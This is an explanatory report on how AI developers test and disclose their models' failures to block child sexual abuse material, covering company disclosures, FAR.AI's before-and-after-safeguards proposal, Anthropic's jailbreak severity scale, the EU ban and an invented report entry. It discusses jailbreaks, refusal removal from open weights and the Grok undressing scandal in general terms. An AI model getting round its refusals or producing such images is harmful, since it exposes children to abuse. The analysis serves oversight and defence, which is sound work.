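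Runway, which makes AI video tools, describes its safeguards in general terms. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, says the company screens its training data, tests models before release "to the extent legally permissible", and scans what users upload. The only result he gives is that Runway sent 516 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in 2025. That number depends on how many people use Runway and how well it detects abuse, so an increase could be good or bad news. The description at least commits the company to particular safeguards, which a regulator or journalist could ask about.

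Some developers report nothing, as when xAI first released Grok 4, and others leave out some information. OpenAI says it tested its image models on higher-risk categories around minors but gives no results. Readers can't tell whether the results were good, bad or legally difficult to publish. A sentence explaining the omission would help them and wouldn't give offenders any useful information.

### What companies told Thorn

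The companies that signed the 2024 child-safety principles agreed to report their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) covers the first year for 11 of them. Companies could answer a survey, point to their own published reports, or both. Thorn did not audit the answers, and it looked for gaps between promises and practice only at companies that agreed to that analysis.

The table shows what eight companies said about testing, and the counts they gave from their AI services. A dash means the company gave no count in the review's chapter on deployment. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their existing reports.

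| Company | Testing | Counts from use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested all its deployed models | 859 CSAM uploads |
| Google | Over 19,000 adversarial prompts; over 700,000 responses evaluated in 2024 | More than 600 apparent CSAM uploads in 2024 |
| Meta | Tests as extensively as the law permits | – |
| OpenAI | Tests text, image, video and audio models | – |
| Mistral AI | Automated tests of text and multimodal models | 0 CSAM uploads |
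| Metaphysic | Two trial exercises | 0 CSAM uploads or outputs |
| Civitai | Has no models of its own; doesn't test others' before hosting them | 338,292 prohibited prompts; 191 CSAM outputs |
| Invoke | Has no models of its own | 3,302 prohibited prompts |

None of the eight gives a refusal failure rate in the chapters on developing and deploying models. Google's 700,000 responses would be enough to measure a very low rate, but Google doesn't say how many of them failed. Meta calls its testing "highly effective" but gives no result that would let anyone check this.

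The ratio of Civitai's 191 outputs to its 338,292 prohibited prompts, 0.06%, isn't a failure rate, because both numbers include only what Civitai detected. Civitai says its output detectors are 75% to 80% accurate, and it can't see what people make after downloading a model from its site.

Comparing companies by their number of reports to NCMEC can also mislead, because companies report different things. Invoke sent 3,302 reports, one for each prohibited prompt it detected. Civitai detected about a hundred times as many prompts but sent 191 reports, because it reported only images that a person had confirmed as CSAM.

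The signatories can keep all their promises without publishing a failure rate. They committed to testing their models within the law and to trying to provide a child-safety section that details the steps they take, but not to including results in it. Anthropic added such a section to its model cards during the year. Mistral AI was waiting for details of the EU's AI Act, and Civitai hadn't yet asked the people who upload models to provide one.

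OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a policy blueprint for the United States, covers companies' reports to NCMEC rather than reports of a model's remaining risk. It recommends that companies state who did what, where and when, flag urgent cases, and mark material as confirmed AI-generated, suspected or unknown. It also recommends combining reports about the same user or incident. These changes should help investigators reach children sooner. But combining reports would reduce the number a company files even if the amount of abuse stayed the same, making annual totals an even worse measure of safety.

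The blueprint doesn't ask developers to publish failure rates, but it does recommend legal protection for good-faith testing. The lack of such protection is one reason developers often can't publish those rates. OpenAI also wants states to make it clearly illegal to attempt to generate CSAM with a prompt, even if the safeguards block it. States would need to adopt both proposals together, because outlawing attempts without protecting good-faith testing would put honest testers at greater risk. In a foreword, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah write that the strength of a voluntary framework "depends on the specificity of its commitments". By that standard, a promise to publish a particular measurement would be stronger than a promise to test.

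### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proposal from FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish two sets of results, one showing what a model can do before they add safeguards and the other showing how well the safeguards work, including under attack. A model may seem safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous. If so, its safeguards may be inadequate for a more knowledgeable successor. A model that refuses reliably may still be very dangerous if someone steals its weights or finds a way around its refusals.

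FAR.AI illustrated this by testing four models from 2024 on chemical weapons. It measured the models' knowledge with questions about hazardous chemistry mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
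| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

FAR.AI set illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it says are arbitrary. Only GPT-4o exceeded both. o1 exceeded only the knowledge limit, so a knowledge test alone would have grouped it with GPT-4o, and a refusal test alone would have grouped it with the two less knowledgeable models. FAR.AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so the first column is a substitute for the test it recommends.

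The argument applies only partly to CSAM. Whether a model has the knowledge to help and whether it will comply are separate questions for chemical weapons. They are nearly the same question for written CSAM, because any fluent model can produce it and even clumsy text is prohibited. A "before" result would be close to 100% for almost every modern text model, so it would usefully remind readers what a downloaded model can do but wouldn't help them compare models.

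Image generators differ in how realistically they can depict a child or copy a real child's likeness, so a "before" result would be more informative. But testing this directly would mean making illegal images, so a developer without legal authority to do that has to rely on lawful substitutes.

Under FAR.AI's method, a model can also be safe to release widely because it has little knowledge, provided it refuses reliably. Developers can't make a similar allowance for a weak image generator, because even a crude image of abuse may be illegal and may harm the child it resembles.

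For CSAM, it is more useful to compare layers of protection. A developer could report failure rates for the model alone, for the complete service and, if the weights are open, for a copy with its refusals removed. These rates would show how much of the safety depends on protections that an attacker can bypass or remove.

FAR.AI also recommends that government AI security institutes receive models without safeguards, under strict security. To run CSAM tests, an institute would need legal authority as well as access to the model.

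### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Besides measuring a system's failure rate, a developer has to decide how urgently to deal with each new jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again in 2026. The scale covers attacks on computer systems. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

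Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The total gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if a single output is severe enough to need a response or if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

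Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

That reasoning works poorly for CSAM. If a jailbreak gets a popular image editor to sexualise photographs of real children, it arguably adds no capability and counts only as "informational", because offenders can already do this with altered open-weight models. Anthropic could raise the level because of how severe a single output is, but it's unclear from the draft whether Anthropic can do so once scoring has stopped.

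The Grok scandal is strong evidence against relying on the comparison with existing tools. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, yet putting the ability in a reply button on a large social network led to a flood of new images. Many of the people who used it would probably never have installed a specialised tool. The comparison still has some value when a developer with limited staff has to choose what to fix first, because closing one more route may prevent little abuse if offenders already have a better tool at home.

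The breadth measure has a similar problem. A jailbreak that works for only one software flaw scores 0 on breadth. A jailbreak that works only on photographs of one child would score just as low, even though it could greatly harm that child.

Parts of Anthropic's scale would also work for child sexual abuse requests, and these criticisms don't apply to its intended purpose. Ease of use and discoverability are relevant because they affect how quickly any jailbreak spreads. Capability gain is also a reasonable measure for grooming advice or technical help with an abuse-image system, where the harm depends on how much the model adds.

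A scale for CSAM could replace capability gain with the severity of the output, giving most weight to realistic images and identifiable children. It could also include the number of people with access to the affected product. Developers would always have to fix the failure behind a confirmed output and file any legally required report. They would use the rating only to decide which failures to fix first, because a low rating could otherwise become a reason to tolerate a crime.

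### How much detail to publish

Published figures let outsiders check a company's claims, compare systems and notice when a new version is worse. They also give the company a reason to improve. Without them, parents, schools and businesses have to choose products by reputation, and regulators may learn about a weakness only after a scandal.

The main objection to publishing these figures is that they could guide offenders to the weakest system. Portnoff and Simpson report that Civitai told Thorn it was looking for a way to add safety information to its model pages without directing "bad actors toward models lacking proper safeguards". The concern is most serious for a site that hosts thousands of downloadable models, because a note that nobody had cleaned a model's training data would show offenders which model to download.

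The argument for withholding failure rates is weaker for a hosted service. An offender can find out whether a chatbot refuses by trying it, and offenders already share what works. Those who want no refusals at all can find altered models that uploaders openly label as such. Learning that one monitored service fails on 0.1% of requests and another on 0.3% would not help them much.

Some details would greatly help people trying to generate this material. A breakdown showing that most failures occurred in one language, or under one type of jailbreak, would be close to instructions for getting past the model's refusals. Publishing a figure that describes a weakness is also more dangerous before the weakness is fixed than a month after.

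Publishing also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A developer that tests rigorously and reports a 16% failure rate looks worse than a competitor that uses easier tests and reports zero, or one that reports nothing. This is a good argument for a common reporting format that includes the test's difficulty. It also makes purely voluntary disclosure less likely to last.

As a compromise, developers could publish a summary and give the full results to vetted bodies. The summary would include overall rates, their upper bounds, the number of trials and a list of what the developer did not test. Vetted bodies would also see the requests, the jailbreaks, the results by language and the grader's mistakes. They could rerun part of the test and publish a short statement on whether the summary was fair.

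This would work only if the body could verify what it received. Thorn's review is valuable, but it relied on companies' own accounts. Thorn also supplies detection tools to some of the companies it reviews, including OpenAI, so it would be an awkward choice of auditor even if it had access to verify their claims. A government institute would be more independent, though it might be reluctant to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. Requiring the body to publish its conclusion and any refusal of access would reduce that problem.

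The vetted body could usually work from counts, request texts and records of which safeguard acted, so it doesn't need to receive illegal material. It could inspect outputs only where the law allows. Academic researchers should also have some route to vetted access, because they found several of the measurement problems described in earlier sections.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to prohibit systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026, as has the ban on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Breaching either ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

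The law mainly binds providers, the companies that put an AI system on the EU market or into service. A provider breaks the law if it intends the system to produce CSAM. It also breaks the law if all of the following are true:

1. CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or features.
2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
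3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

Under the AI Act, deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, break the law only if they use it for the purpose of producing the material. The Act doesn't place duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so criminal law applies to offenders at home. EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to extend criminal law to AI-generated abuse material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

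The ban takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 directive that deals mainly with visual material and live performances. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that writes a sexual story about a child, although most developers prohibit such stories.

The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, usage restrictions, and systems for detecting and reporting abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to meet this test.

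The law sets no maximum failure rate, and the ban doesn't itself require any provider to publish its failure rate. But a provider that has to show its safeguards work will need evidence. Providers must consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't need significant technical modification, which would include well-known jailbreaks, so a test that used only plain requests would leave out part of what the law covers.

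Removing safeguards by changing a model's weights is a harder case. It is plainly a technical modification, but it may not be a significant one if a free tool can do it in minutes, as Financial Times reporters found. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. That suggests lawmakers didn't expect a company to recall copies it no longer controls, but it leaves open whether the company should have released the weights. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the bans until 8 January 2027, so the answer may become clearer.

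The ban allows testing only where national law already gives the tester a defence, so a company in a country without such a defence gains no new protection.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office are responsible for enforcement, which has started unevenly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators under the AI Act and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary. For now, published results may be the main evidence outsiders have in those countries.

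### A model report entry

The entry below uses invented figures for an imaginary text model, Example-3.1, which its developer offers both as a hosted chatbot and as a download. A failure is a response containing written CSAM, and each upper bound is at the 95% level.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Example-3.1, text only, in seven languages; hosted chatbot and open weights |
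| Layers tested | Model alone; full service with system prompt, input filter and output filter. Account monitoring was off |
| Release limits for the hosted service, set before testing | Upper bound below 0.5% for direct requests and below 2% under jailbreak |
| Direct requests, model alone | 12 failures in 3,000 distinct requests (0.40%); upper bound 0.65% |
| Direct requests, full service | 1 failure in the same 3,000 requests (0.03%); upper bound 0.16%, or 0.36% allowing for failures the grader missed |
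| Conversations, full service | 4 failures in 400 (1.0%); upper bound 2.3% |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 240 failures in 4,000 attempts (6.0%); upper bound about 7% |
| Jailbreaks, full service | 28 failures in 4,000 attempts (0.7%); upper bound 1.2%. Most effective tactic: 14 in 200 (7%) |
| After safeguard removal, open weights | 196 failures in 200 requests (98%) |
| Grader error, direct requests, full service | People confirmed 1 of 9 flagged responses as a failure, and found no failures in 1,500 randomly chosen responses that the grader had passed |
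| Over-refusal, full service | 18 refusals in 1,000 legitimate requests (1.8%); upper bound 2.7% |
| Not tested | Other languages; jailbreaks not yet public; copies trained further on CSAM; failures missed by the grader under jailbreak; legitimate conversations |
| Incidents in the first 90 days | 3 confirmed failures, fixed after 1, 2 and 9 days; 2 used a jailbreak outside the test |

The grader's error has a large effect on the best result in the table. One failure in 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.16%. But people checked only 1,500 of the responses the grader passed, so the grader could have missed failures in up to 0.2% of them. Adding the two gives a cautious bound of 0.36%. The developer could lower this bound more by having people read more responses than by sending more requests.

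The jailbreak test tried 20 tactics on each of 200 requests, for a total of 4,000 attempts. The developer assumed a correlation of 0.1 between attempts that share a request. With that correlation, the 4,000 attempts are equivalent to about 1,380 independent ones, and the upper bound for the full service rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

The hosted chatbot meets both limits, but one tactic included in the average works 7% of the time. Someone who knew it would succeed about once in 14 attempts unless account monitoring stopped them first. The developer should fix that weakness before release or explain why it didn't. It should report the rate in the public entry but name the tactic only to the vetted body.

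The release limits apply only to the chatbot. Someone who downloads the model faces no filters and can remove the refusals, so the relevant result is 98%. The developer would have to justify releasing the weights on other grounds, such as how little the model adds to what people can already download, and should publish that reasoning beside the figure.

An entry like this goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model, the system prompt, a filter or the product around them. If the developer added an image generator to Example-3.1, none of these results would cover it. The incident record can also reveal mistakes in the test. Two of the three failures involved a jailbreak that hadn't been tried, so the developer should add it to the next test and publish the new rate even if it is worse.
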